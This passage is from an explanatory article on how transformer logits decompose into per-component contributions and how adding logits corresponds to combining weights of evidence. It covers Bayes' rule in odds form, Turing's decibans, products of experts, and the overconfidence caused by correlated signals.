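# Adding logits: how neural networks combine evidence from parallel circuits

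## What is a logit, and where does a network add logits together?

A logit is the raw score that a neural network computes for one of its possible answers. An image classifier with a thousand categories computes a thousand logits for each picture. A language model computes one for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then converts the scores into probabilities. In transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, each logit is a sum of terms from many parts of the network.

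Adding scores can be a way of weighing evidence. If each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a signal is under one answer than under another), and the signals are independent given the right answer, then adding the terms combines the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, speculate that language models in general tend to solve tasks by adding up several independent circuits, because it is easier to combine evidence from a few simple circuits than to carry out one long chain of steps.

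### Odds and log-odds

If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are symmetrical around even chances, so a probability of 90% corresponds to +2.20 and 10% to −2.20. The scale stretches out near certainty, so moving from 90% to 99% takes 2.40 nats, slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whatever the starting point, and two nats multiply them by a little over seven.

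### From scores to probabilities

The formula that converts logits into probabilities is the softmax. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With $z_a$ for the logit of answer *a*,

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b.$$

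The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the odds between those two answers. Only these differences affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, which is why *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) remarks that logits have no absolute scale. The statement that some part of a network "adds 3 to the logit of *Italy*" is uninformative until we know what the same part adds to the logits of other countries.

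Researchers deal with this in two ways. Some centre the logits, subtracting the average over all answers, as Chughtai and colleagues do. Others pick two answers and look only at the difference, often under the name of logit difference or margin. The margin is easier to interpret, though with more than two answers it fixes only the odds between the chosen pair. The log-odds of one answer against all the rest together are $z_a - \log \sum_{j \neq a} e^{z_j}$, where every other logit has a say. (Statisticians use the word "logit" for the log-odds themselves. With only two answers the difference between the two scores is the same thing.)

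Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a penalty. For networks of this kind, the penalty is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.61 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes add a lot to it. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If some context continues with one particular token in 70% of cases, the network gets a lower average loss by giving that token a probability of 70% than by giving it 60% or 95%.

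A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives a 90% probability are correct. The loss pushes the network towards calibration on the training data but doesn't guarantee it, and calibration is even less certain on other kinds of data.

### How a transformer builds its scores

A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token in its input, called the token's embedding. Each layer then computes another vector and adds it to a running total. At any depth, this total equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

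Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's: a head at the last word of a sentence can fetch something from the subject at the beginning. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work at a single position, passing the vector there through a bank of simple non-linear units. An attention layer holds many heads, and the standard description stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and get

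$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r_1 + W_O^{2} r_2.$$

So each head in effect writes its own vector into the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final stream: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. (Any classifier whose last layer is linear allows a coarser version of the same reading, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.)

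### One logit, term by term

The final stream is the sum $x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l$, where *e* is the embedding, $a_i$ are the outputs of the attention heads and $m_l$ are the outputs of the MLP layers. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of its dot products with each part. If $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of answer *y*, the logit of *y* would therefore be $u_y \cdot e + \sum_i u_y \cdot a_i + \sum_l u_y \cdot m_l$, with one term for each component.

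Real transformers insert one more step. Before the unembedding they normalise the stream, which in many recent models means dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, ρ, and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. The constants can go into $u_y$. The division is more awkward, since ρ depends on all the components at once. The way round it is to run the network, record the value that ρ took, and treat it as a fixed number:

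$$z_y = \frac{u_y \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_i \frac{u_y \cdot a_i}{\rho} + \sum_l \frac{u_y \cdot m_l}{\rho}.$$

This is direct logit attribution, which goes back to the framework of Elhage and colleagues. Each term is the component's logit contribution. (Older models also subtract the mean of the entries, which is a fixed linear operation and does no harm to the split.)

In a small example, the stream has two entries and is the sum of three components: the embedding (1, 3), the output of one attention head (5, −1) and the output of one MLP layer (1, −1). The sum is (7, 1), whose root mean square is 5. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for *Italy* and (0, 2) for *Spain*.

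| Component | Adds to *Italy* | Adds to *Spain* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Attention head | 1.8 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| MLP layer | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.4 | +2.6 |

The margin of 2.6 nats corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 for *Italy* over *Spain*. In the first row, the embedding raises the logit of *Italy* by one point but slightly reduces its margin over *Spain*, because it raises the logit of *Spain* more.

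Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied this decomposition to Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Their prompts list twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as *foo* or *bar* according to its class, and end with a thirteenth sentence for the model to label. The right label's logit exceeded the wrong label's by 0.68 nats on average. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 of that margin, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats. Over all prompts, the sum of the computed terms differed from the model's actual margin by 0.045 nats on average. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to other language models, reports an error of at most 0.0001.

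### Sub-circuits and ablation

A sub-circuit is a part of the network that computes one signal and adds its own term to the output scores. It may include several heads and MLP layers. This makes it a more useful unit than an architectural component such as a head, which need not correspond to one piece of evidence.

Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a toy network that decides whether a whole number is divisible by 6. One sub-circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5. The "true" score minus the "false" score is +0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and 9, and −1.5 for 7. The sign is always right, although neither sub-circuit would be enough alone. However, log-odds of +0.5 give only a 62% probability that 12 is divisible by 6, when it certainly is. Multiplying all three terms by ten would raise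 this above 99% without changing any decision, so a network can get every answer right even if the sizes of its terms give inaccurate probabilities.

Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, which usually means replacing its output and looking at what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use. Averages can also mislead. Gao and Gao kept 67 chosen heads running at the final position, along with the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head there with its average over ordinary text. The margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79 nats, but this was weak evidence against their circuit, because keeping a random set of the same number of heads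 gave a similar margin (−0.83). The test distinguished good sets of heads from bad ones only when the averages came from closely matched prompts.

Ablation and direct attribution measure different things and can give very different results. Attention in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B contributes little to the margin directly (the +0.14 above). Yet these layers contain the heads that look up the matching labels, and ablating twenty of those heads together on fresh prompts reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating random heads made almost no difference. Only about a third of what the twenty heads write goes straight to the logits. Later heads and MLP layers use the rest and pass it on, and direct attribution credits each nat to whichever component wrote it last. The direct term may therefore be only a side effect for a component that works mainly through others. *Discovering Interpretable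 Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into readable programs, criticizes many studies for treating such side effects as explanations.

The fixed scale is a second source of disagreement. In the miniature example, subtracting the head's +2.2 with ρ fixed at 5 leaves a margin of 0.4. Deleting the head from the network also shrinks the stream, so ρ drops to 2 and the margin is 1.0.

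### A sum that holds for any transformer

Gao and Gao rightly call their decomposition "an accounting identity". It follows from the network's architecture, so a transformer with random weights satisfies it as well as a trained one does. The fact that the terms add up to the logit is therefore not evidence of how a particular model reasons.

Not every term carries information about the prompt, either. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that 36 of the 5,120 entries in the final vector of a model named pythia-12b take extreme values on most inputs. For very common words like *the* and *a*, those 36 entries contribute about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 together. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, so they are useful. But they mostly encode which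 words are common, so in Bayesian terms they are closer to a prior than to a piece of evidence.

The size of a term can also depend on what the other terms already supply. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding passes directly to the unembedding. At best, such a model can approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows the current one, as *Obama* often follows *Barack*. Every larger transformer has the same direct path, but its other components also predict part of those frequencies, so the direct path comes to represent roughly what they leave over. Its contribution still enters the sum in the same way, but on its own it doesn't measure the weight of the evidence from the current token.

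The terms therefore add by construction. Each term may still depend on more than its own signal, and even if it doesn't, the terms may not be correctly weighted or independent pieces of evidence.

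## Why does adding logits multiply likelihood ratios?

The softmax turns addition into multiplication. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives this as the reason for using exponentials. If one sub-circuit adds 0.7 to the logit difference between two answers, it doubles the odds. If another adds 1.1, it triples them, and together they multiply the odds by six. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds, and it specifies how large the factor for each signal should be.

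### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let *H* be a hypothesis, ¬*H* the statement that *H* is false, and *s* a signal. Bayes' rule says that $P(H \mid s) = P(s \mid H)\,P(H)/P(s)$. The same formula for ¬*H* has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(H \mid s)}{P(\neg H \mid s)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(s \mid H)}{P(s \mid \neg H)}.$$

The odds after the signal equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio.

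When a second signal *t* arrives, the rule applies again, with *s* now part of what is known. The new factor is $P(t \mid H, s)/P(t \mid \neg H, s)$. Suppose that *s* tells nothing more about *t* once it is settled whether *H* is true. Then *s* drops out of both probabilities, and the factor is simply the likelihood ratio of *t* on its own. This is conditional independence, and it has to hold both when *H* is true and when *H* is false. For *n* such signals, taking logarithms gives

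$$\log \frac{P(H \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)}{P(\neg H \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(s_i \mid H)}{P(s_i \mid \neg H)}.$$

Each term in the sum is one signal's weight of evidence. It is positive if the signal is more common when *H* is true than when *H* is false, negative if less common, and zero if equally common.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, illustrates the sum with a man who has died. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds on that cause are 1 to 4. Three further facts about this man are known. (Turing admits that his figures are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

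| Fact | Frequency among heart-failure deaths | Frequency among other deaths | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | +0.98 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.40 | +0.88 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.00 | +2.30 |
| All three | | | 64.00 | +4.16 |

The prior contributes −1.39 nats, which leaves +2.77. The odds on heart failure are therefore 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

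### Turing, Good and the deciban

Turing measured the same weights in decibans. One deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, about 1.26, and a nat is about 4.3 decibans. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) traces the name to British work on the German naval Enigma cipher, where Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. The codebreakers entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so they called the procedure Banburismus and the unit a ban. Good thought a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can sense.

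In *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey, Good recalls telling Turing that his "factor in favour of a hypothesis" was an application of Bayes' theorem. Turing answered "I suppose so", though his own paper gives "Bayes' Theorem" as another name for his principle. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, but Good came to doubt whether Peirce had defined it correctly.

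The logarithm was mainly a convenience. Turing remarks that such products sometimes involve thousands of factors, and clerks can add thousands of small numbers far more easily than multiply them. Good's contribution was to suggest recording whole numbers of half-decibans instead of decimals like 3.6, which saved a lot of writing and eyestrain.

### Independent given the answer

Conditional independence is easy to confuse with plain independence, where one signal doesn't change the probability of another even if the answer is unknown. Turing's signals aren't plainly independent. On his figures, 21% of all men have a father who died of heart failure, but 26% of men who died in bed do. This is because dying in bed raises the probability that a man died of heart failure from 20% to 40%, and men who died of heart failure are more likely to have a father who did too. Once the cause of a man's death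 is known, whether he died in bed doesn't change the probability that his father died of heart failure.

Something similar happens whenever two yes-or-no signals are independent given the answer and each is informative. Let the first signal appear with probability $a_1$ if *H* is true and $b_1$ if it is false, and the second with probabilities $a_2$ and $b_2$. Their covariance over all cases is

$$P(H)\,P(\neg H)\,(a_1 - b_1)(a_2 - b_2),$$

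which is zero only if one of the signals is useless or the answer is already certain. So finding that two of a network's internal signals are correlated over a whole dataset doesn't show that adding their weights is a mistake. The correlation has to be measured separately within each answer.

Signals can also be independent overall but completely dependent given the answer. Toss two fair coins and let *H* be the statement that they match. Seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of heads on the other. It doesn't change the probability of *H* either, so each coin has a weight of evidence of zero. Adding the two weights leaves the probability of *H* at 50%, even though the two coins together determine whether *H* is true.

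### Combining forecasters

A series of LessWrong posts, announced in *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo* (Vaintrob, 2025), makes a similar argument about neural networks. One post compares a network's parallel circuits to a group of forecasters. Suppose two forecasters are perfectly calibrated and "maximally independent", meaning that their predictions are independent once the outcome is fixed. The post claims that the best way to combine their forecasts is to add their log-odds. If *n* such forecasters each give an event odds of 2 to 1, the combined odds are $2^n$ to 1. With ten forecasters, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%, although each forecaster alone gave a probability of only 67%.

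The post also describes the condition as the forecasters having information that doesn't overlap. That is too loose, because two informative signals that are independent given the answer still carry some information about each other, as the bed and the father do.

A reader asked in the comments for a formal statement of the rule. Write $\ell(p)$ for the log-odds of a probability *p*. Let the signals $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be independent of one another given *H* and given ¬*H*, and let forecaster *i* start from the common prior, see only $s_i$, and report $p_i = P(H \mid s_i)$. Then

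$$\ell\big(P(H \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i) - (n-1)\,\ell\big(P(H)\big).$$

Each forecaster's log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence from that forecaster's signal. Adding the log-odds of *n* forecasters therefore counts the prior *n* times, while Bayes' rule counts it once.

The formula still holds when we don't know what the forecasters saw, because we can treat each forecast as the signal. This requires that *H* is true in 70% of the cases where a forecaster says 70%, and likewise for every other probability, and that the forecasts are independent given whether *H* is true.

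### Counting the prior once

The rule in the post is exact when the prior odds are even, because the log-odds of 50% are zero and the correction disappears. Otherwise, it can be badly wrong.

Suppose one person in a hundred has some disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Each of two tests is positive for 99% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it, and the results are independent given whether someone has it. One positive result multiplies the odds by 99, bringing them to 1 to 1. A second multiplies them by 99 again, bringing them to 99 to 1. Adding the log-odds of the two separate conclusions instead gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is even odds.

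We can confirm the larger figure by counting. Among a million people, 10,000 have the disease, and 9,801 of them test positive twice. So do 99 of the 990,000 people without the disease. The odds that someone who tests positive twice has the disease are therefore 9,801 to 99, or 99 to 1.

The uncorrected sum can also be far too confident. If an event has a prior probability of 90% and two forecasters have learned nothing more, both will report 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but adding their log-odds gives odds of 81 to 1 when the correct odds are still 9 to 1. The correct answer for the crowd of ten at 2 to 1 also depends on the prior. If the prior odds are 2 to 1, the ten forecasts contain no evidence and the combined odds should stay at 2 to 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 2, each forecaster has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by four, and the combined odds should be over 500,000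 to 1.

Assuming even prior odds is an old simplification. Good notes that the statistician Harold Jeffreys always did so in his 1939 book, which made the weight of evidence equal to the final log-odds. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) also sets the prior to 50%, which reduces a formula that includes the prior to plain addition. He also claims that every transformer with sigmoid units (an S-shaped function that turns log-odds into probabilities) performs a weighted form of Bayesian message-passing, whatever its weights are. But if a network with random weights qualifies, the description can't be used to determine whether a trained network gives its signals the right weights. Coppola's result on exact inference is more demanding, since it requires a weight of 1 on each of two inputs and a constant of 0. For a prior other than 50%, the sum would also need a correction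 of $-\ell(P(H))$.

If each sub-circuit writes only a weight of evidence and a single separate term supplies the prior, the network doesn't have to subtract anything. The outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found, which mostly encode how common each word is, could supply that prior. Adding the sub-circuits' outputs counts the prior more than once if each output is a complete forecast that already includes it.

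### More than two answers

With many possible answers, Bayes' rule gives each answer *y* a score of its own. If the signals are independent given each answer, then

$$z_y = \log P(y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid y),$$

and the softmax of these scores gives exactly the right probabilities. The score difference between answers *a* and *b* is the logarithm of their prior odds plus the sum of $\log \frac{P(s_i \mid a)}{P(s_i \mid b)}$. An ideal sub-circuit would therefore write the log-likelihood of its signal under every answer. It could also add any number to all the answers at once, since such a number cancels.

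Turing's codebreaking method was an early version of this. In a Vigenère cipher, a repeating sequence of key letters determines how far each letter of the message moves along the alphabet. If the cipher is written in rows as long as the key, all the letters in a column share a key letter. Turing scored each possible key letter by decoding the column with it and adding a number for each decoded letter, based on how common that letter is in English. Under the key letter B, the first column of his example decodes to C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. The three S's add 17 half-decibans, but the Q subtracts 26. The total for the column is −17, which cuts the odds on B by a factor of about seven.

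Turing notes that treating the letters as independent is "not quite correct" here, though it is a useful approximation. If the key letter is B, the letters of the column are close to independent. If it isn't B, one of the other 25 letters encoded the whole column, so the first cipher letter gives some information about which one it was, and hence about the next cipher letter. Good remarks that independence under both *H* and ¬*H* usually requires each to be a simple hypothesis, not a collection of possibilities like "any key but B".

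The weight-of-evidence reading of logits works best on the margin between two particular answers, and less well on one answer against all the rest. For example, suppose answers A, B and C are equally likely, and each of two signals appears with a probability of 50% under A, 90% under B and 10% under C, independently given the answer. Each signal alone has a weight of zero for A against "B or C", because the average of 90% and 10% is 50%. However, both signals appear together in 25% of cases under A and 41% of cases under "B or C", so the pair is evidence against A. The softmax handles this correctly if each answer has its own score, giving A 23%, B 76% and C 1% when both signals appear.

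### A product of experts

Adding logits also has a description that needs no assumption about evidence. Suppose two sub-circuits write the scores $u_y$ and $v_y$. Each set of scores, put through the softmax alone, would give a probability distribution, $p_y = e^{u_y}/U$ and $q_y = e^{v_y}/V$, where *U* and *V* are the totals. For the summed scores,

$$\frac{e^{u_y + v_y}}{\sum_j e^{u_j + v_j}} = \frac{UV\, p_y q_y}{UV \sum_j p_j q_j} = \frac{p_y q_y}{\sum_j p_j q_j}.$$

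The network's output is thus the two distributions multiplied together and rescaled to add up to 1. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls this a product of experts. He introduced it to model data such as images of handwritten digits, where one expert might constrain the overall shape of a digit and others the strokes in small patches. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion* (2014) gives the version that applies to logits, which predicts an answer from an input.

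A product of distributions can be much more concentrated than any of its factors. Suppose one expert gives *Italy* 50%, *Spain* 49% and *France* 1%, and another gives them 50%, 1% and 49%. The normalized product gives *Italy* 96%, because each of its rivals gets only 1% from one of the experts. A single expert can effectively rule out an answer by giving it a probability close to zero.

Hinton also describes a way of sampling from a product that makes the multiplication easier to picture. Each expert draws an answer at random from its own distribution, and they all redraw until their answers match. If two forecasters each put the odds on "yes" at 2 to 1, both will draw "yes" four times in nine and "no" once in nine, so the odds on "yes" are 4 to 1 when their answers match.

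*DeNetDM* (2024) uses the identity in practice, training a deeper and a shallower image network together as a product of experts. The two networks share one linear classifier, so adding their internal features before the classifier has the same effect as adding their logits after it. (This works only if the classifier has no constant term. Adding the logits would count a constant twice and adding the features would count it once, which is the problem with the prior again.)

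For many answers, the corrected combination of *n* complete forecasts $p_i(y)$ is

$$P(y \mid s_1, \dots, s_n) \propto \frac{\prod_i p_i(y)}{P(y)^{\,n-1}}.$$

A plain product of experts agrees with this if all the answers are equally likely beforehand. That is a fair assumption for an image classifier trained on equal numbers of pictures of each category, but not for words. If *the* is a thousand times as common as *Rome*, the product of two complete forecasts that both start from word frequencies makes *the* a million times as likely as *Rome*, before counting any evidence from the text.

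Hinton points out in a footnote that an expert's output need not be a probability, as long as it is positive. The exponential of any logit contribution is positive, so any set of contributions to a logit forms a product of experts, even in an untrained network. The experts may all depend on the same evidence, and any of them may be badly calibrated.

### Three claims about a sum of logits

The idea that a network adds up independent evidence combines three claims, each of which implies the ones before it. Here, *x* is the input, $s_i(x)$ is the signal that sub-circuit *i* computes, and $t_{i,y}(x)$ is what that sub-circuit adds to the logit of answer *y*.

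1. The terms sum: $z_y(x) = \sum_i t_{i,y}(x)$.
2. Each term depends only on its own signal: $t_{i,y}(x) = g_{i,y}(s_i(x))$ for some function *g*.
3. Each term is the true weight of evidence of a conditionally independent signal: for any two answers *a* and *b*, $g_{i,a}(s_i) - g_{i,b}(s_i) = \log \frac{P(s_i \mid a)}{P(s_i \mid b)}$, the signals are independent given the answer, and one further term supplies the prior.

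Even in perfect Bayesian reasoning, the terms of a sum can depend on more than one signal. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes Bayes' rule for a sequence of observations as a sum of log-likelihoods, each conditioned on all the earlier observations. This sum is exact whether or not the signals are independent, but its second term, $\log P(s_2 \mid y, s_1)$, depends on both signals. If the second signal merely repeats the first, its term is zero, although the same signal would have its full weight if it came alone. A network that calculated this way would give the right probabilities, and a researcher who looked only at the sum couldn't tell it apart from a network in which each term depends only on its own signal.

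Even terms that depend only on their own signals can have the wrong size. Turing found that if a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio in its favour averages exactly 1, which gives a way to check weights of evidence. Good illustrates this with a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. A six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. A sub-circuit that wrote twice the correct weights would still give each term the right sign, but it would multiply the odds by 4 or by 16/25, and the average would be 1.2.

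A signal can pass this check and still often favour the wrong answer. Good reports another of Turing's results: if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its variance in nats must be twice its mean. With a mean of 2 nats, the standard deviation is also 2, so the evidence favours the wrong answer about one time in six. Good calls the variance "disconcertingly large" in radar work and says the same was true of Banburismus.

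Terms of the right size still give wrong probabilities if the signals are not independent given the answer. In the divisibility-by-6 task of Chughtai and colleagues, the signals are evenness and divisibility by 3, and the prior odds are 1 to 5. All multiples of 6 are even, compared with 40% of other numbers, so evenness has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Only 20% of other numbers are divisible by 3, so that signal has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying these gives odds of 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%, that 12 is divisible by 6. The result falls short of certainty because the calculation treats the signals as independent among numbers that aren't multiples of 6, when none of those numbers has both properties. The toy network comes much closer to certainty once its terms are scaled up, so the terms that produce nearly perfect probabilities here are not their signals' weights of evidence.

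## What goes wrong when the signals are correlated?

If two sub-circuits detect the same thing by different routes, the network adds two terms for one piece of evidence. Suppose the signal multiplies the odds on an answer by 4. Each term is 1.39 nats, the correct weight of evidence for the signal on its own, but together they multiply the odds by 16. From even odds, this double counting raises the answer's probability to 94%, when the evidence supports only 80%. With *k* copies of a signal, the sum raises the likelihood ratio to the power *k*. If the ten forecasters who each gave odds of 2 to 1 had all started from even odds and read the same newspaper report, their combined odds should be 2 to 1, not 1,024 to 1.

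The naive sum is the total of every signal's stand-alone weight, added as if the signals were independent given the answer. A classifier that decides by this sum is called naive Bayes, or simple Bayes.

Double counting always distorts the probability, but it changes the decision less often. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, consider two equally likely answers and three signals. The second signal is a copy of the first, and the third is independent of both. Suppose the first signal alone gives one answer a probability *p*, and the third alone gives it a probability *q*. In log-odds, the correct total is $\ell(p) + \ell(q)$, and the naive total, which counts the first signal twice, is $2\ell(p) + \ell(q)$. The two totals lead to different decisions only if the third signal favors the other answer and is between one and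 two times as strong as the first. For example, if *p* is 70% and *q* is 20%, the correct probability is 37% and the naive one is 58%. If *p* and *q* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the decisions would differ in slightly under 10% of cases.

### Many equally good signals

Signals usually overlap in part, and bell-shaped (Gaussian) signals make it easy to calculate what that does. Let a signal *x* have a mean of +μ if the answer is *a* and −μ if it is *b*, with a variance of 1 in both cases. The weight of evidence for *a* over *b* is the difference between the logarithms of the two bell curves:

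$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2} + \frac{(x+\mu)^2}{2} = 2\mu x.$$

Now take *n* such signals, where any two have correlation ρ within each class, so their random errors tend to rise and fall together even once the answer is fixed. If *S* is the total of the readings, the naive sum is 2μ*S*.

To find the correct figure, note that the differences between the readings follow the same distribution whichever answer is right, and they are independent of *S*. So they carry no evidence, and *S* carries all of it. The mean of *S* is +*n*μ or −*n*μ. Its variance is *n* from the separate signals plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρ from the correlations between them. For a bell curve with means of ±*M* and a variance of *V*, the weight of evidence is 2*MS*/*V*, which here gives

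$$\frac{2\,n\mu\,S}{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]} = \frac{2\mu S}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The naive sum is therefore too large by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With ten signals and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. If the naive log-odds is 7.4, or odds of about 1,600 to 1, the correct log-odds is 2.0, or about 7 to 1. A network that used the naive sum would therefore assign an error probability of about 1 in 1,600 to such cases, when the actual error rate is about 1 in 8.

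Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the effective number of signals, which is how many independent signals of the same quality would provide as much evidence. For a correlation of 0.3:

| Signals | Naive sum is too large by a factor of | Effective number of signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 | 300.7 | 3.33 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so beyond the first ten or so, more signals of this kind add almost nothing except false confidence. Weak correlations matter too if there are enough signals. With a thousand signals, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the naive sum eleven times too large. (Negative correlations have the opposite effect. The errors partly cancel, and the naive sum is too small.)

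Turing's check on weights of evidence is that the likelihood ratio for a false hypothesis should average 1. Each of the ten terms passes this check on its own, so checking them one at a time won't reveal the problem. But when μ = 0.5 and the hypothesis is false, the product of the ten likelihood ratios averages about 730,000, because on rare occasions all the signals go wrong together.

In this example, dividing every evidence term by 3.7 gives exactly the right log-odds. If the prior odds are even, this doesn't change any decision. But the prior must not be rescaled, and if it is uneven, the naive sum can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the naive evidence is again 7.4 nats. The naive total gives odds of about 17 to 1 for the answer, while the correct total gives about 13 to 1 against it.

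### A useful signal with a negative weight

A single rescaling works because the signals are interchangeable. Suppose instead that there are two signals with means of ±1 and ±0.5, again with a variance of 1, and that their correlation within each class is 0.8. Taken alone, the first has a weight of $2x_1$ and the second a weight of $x_2$, so the naive sum is $2x_1 + x_2$. For means of $\pm m_1$ and $\pm m_2$, the correct log-odds (with an even prior) is

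$$\frac{2(m_1 - \rho m_2)}{1-\rho^2}\,x_1 + \frac{2(m_2 - \rho m_1)}{1-\rho^2}\,x_2,$$

which comes to $3.33x_1 - 1.67x_2$. A high reading of the second signal favours answer *a* if it is all we know, but counts against *a* once we also know the first reading.

The readings $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 1$ both favor *a*, and naively adding their log-odds gives 1.4, or odds of about 4 to 1 for *a*. But if *a* is right, the first reading is 0.8 below its mean and the second is 0.5 above. If *b* is right, they are 1.2 and 1.5 above. Errors with a correlation of 0.8 rarely go in opposite directions, so *b* fits better even though it requires larger errors. The correct log-odds is −1.0, or about 2.7 to 1 against *a*. The second signal is useful mainly for estimating the noise in the first, and subtracting it removes some of that noise.

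We can also calculate how often each rule picks the wrong answer.

| Rule | Log-odds for *a* | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First signal only | $2x_1$ | 15.9% |
| Naive sum | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 19.1% |
| Correct sum | $3.33x_1 - 1.67x_2$ | 13.2% |

Adding the second signal at its stand-alone weight is worse than ignoring it. With the correct weights, the pair provides an average of 2.5 nats of evidence for the right answer, the same as two independent signals with these means, so the correlation itself does no harm here. The correct weight for the second signal is zero at a correlation of 0.5 and negative above 0.5.

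Multiplying $2x_1 + x_2$ by a constant can't give the correct formula, but the correct formula is still a sum in which each term depends only on its own signal. The first two of the three claims about a sum of logits therefore hold. The third fails because the terms aren't the signals' stand-alone weights of evidence. This makes it risky to judge a sub-circuit by comparing its term with its signal's stand-alone weight, since a term that seems to push the wrong way may be correct.

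The same thing happens with yes-or-no signals. Domingos and Pazzani look at concepts that are true if at least *m* out of *n* features are present. A sum can represent these perfectly by counting the features and comparing the count with a threshold. But when at least 8 of 25 features are needed, a naive sum with exact probabilities misclassifies examples with only 6 or 7 as positive. The fix is to add a constant to one side's score. In preliminary experiments with fewer than 18 features, Domingos and Pazzani found that a suitable constant made every decision correct.

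### When the dependence cancels

The additive form survived in the Gaussian examples because the signals depended on each other in the same way under both answers. Wu and colleagues, in the survey *Top 10 Algorithms in Data Mining* (2008), state the general condition. Suppose the probability of a set of signals under each answer has the form

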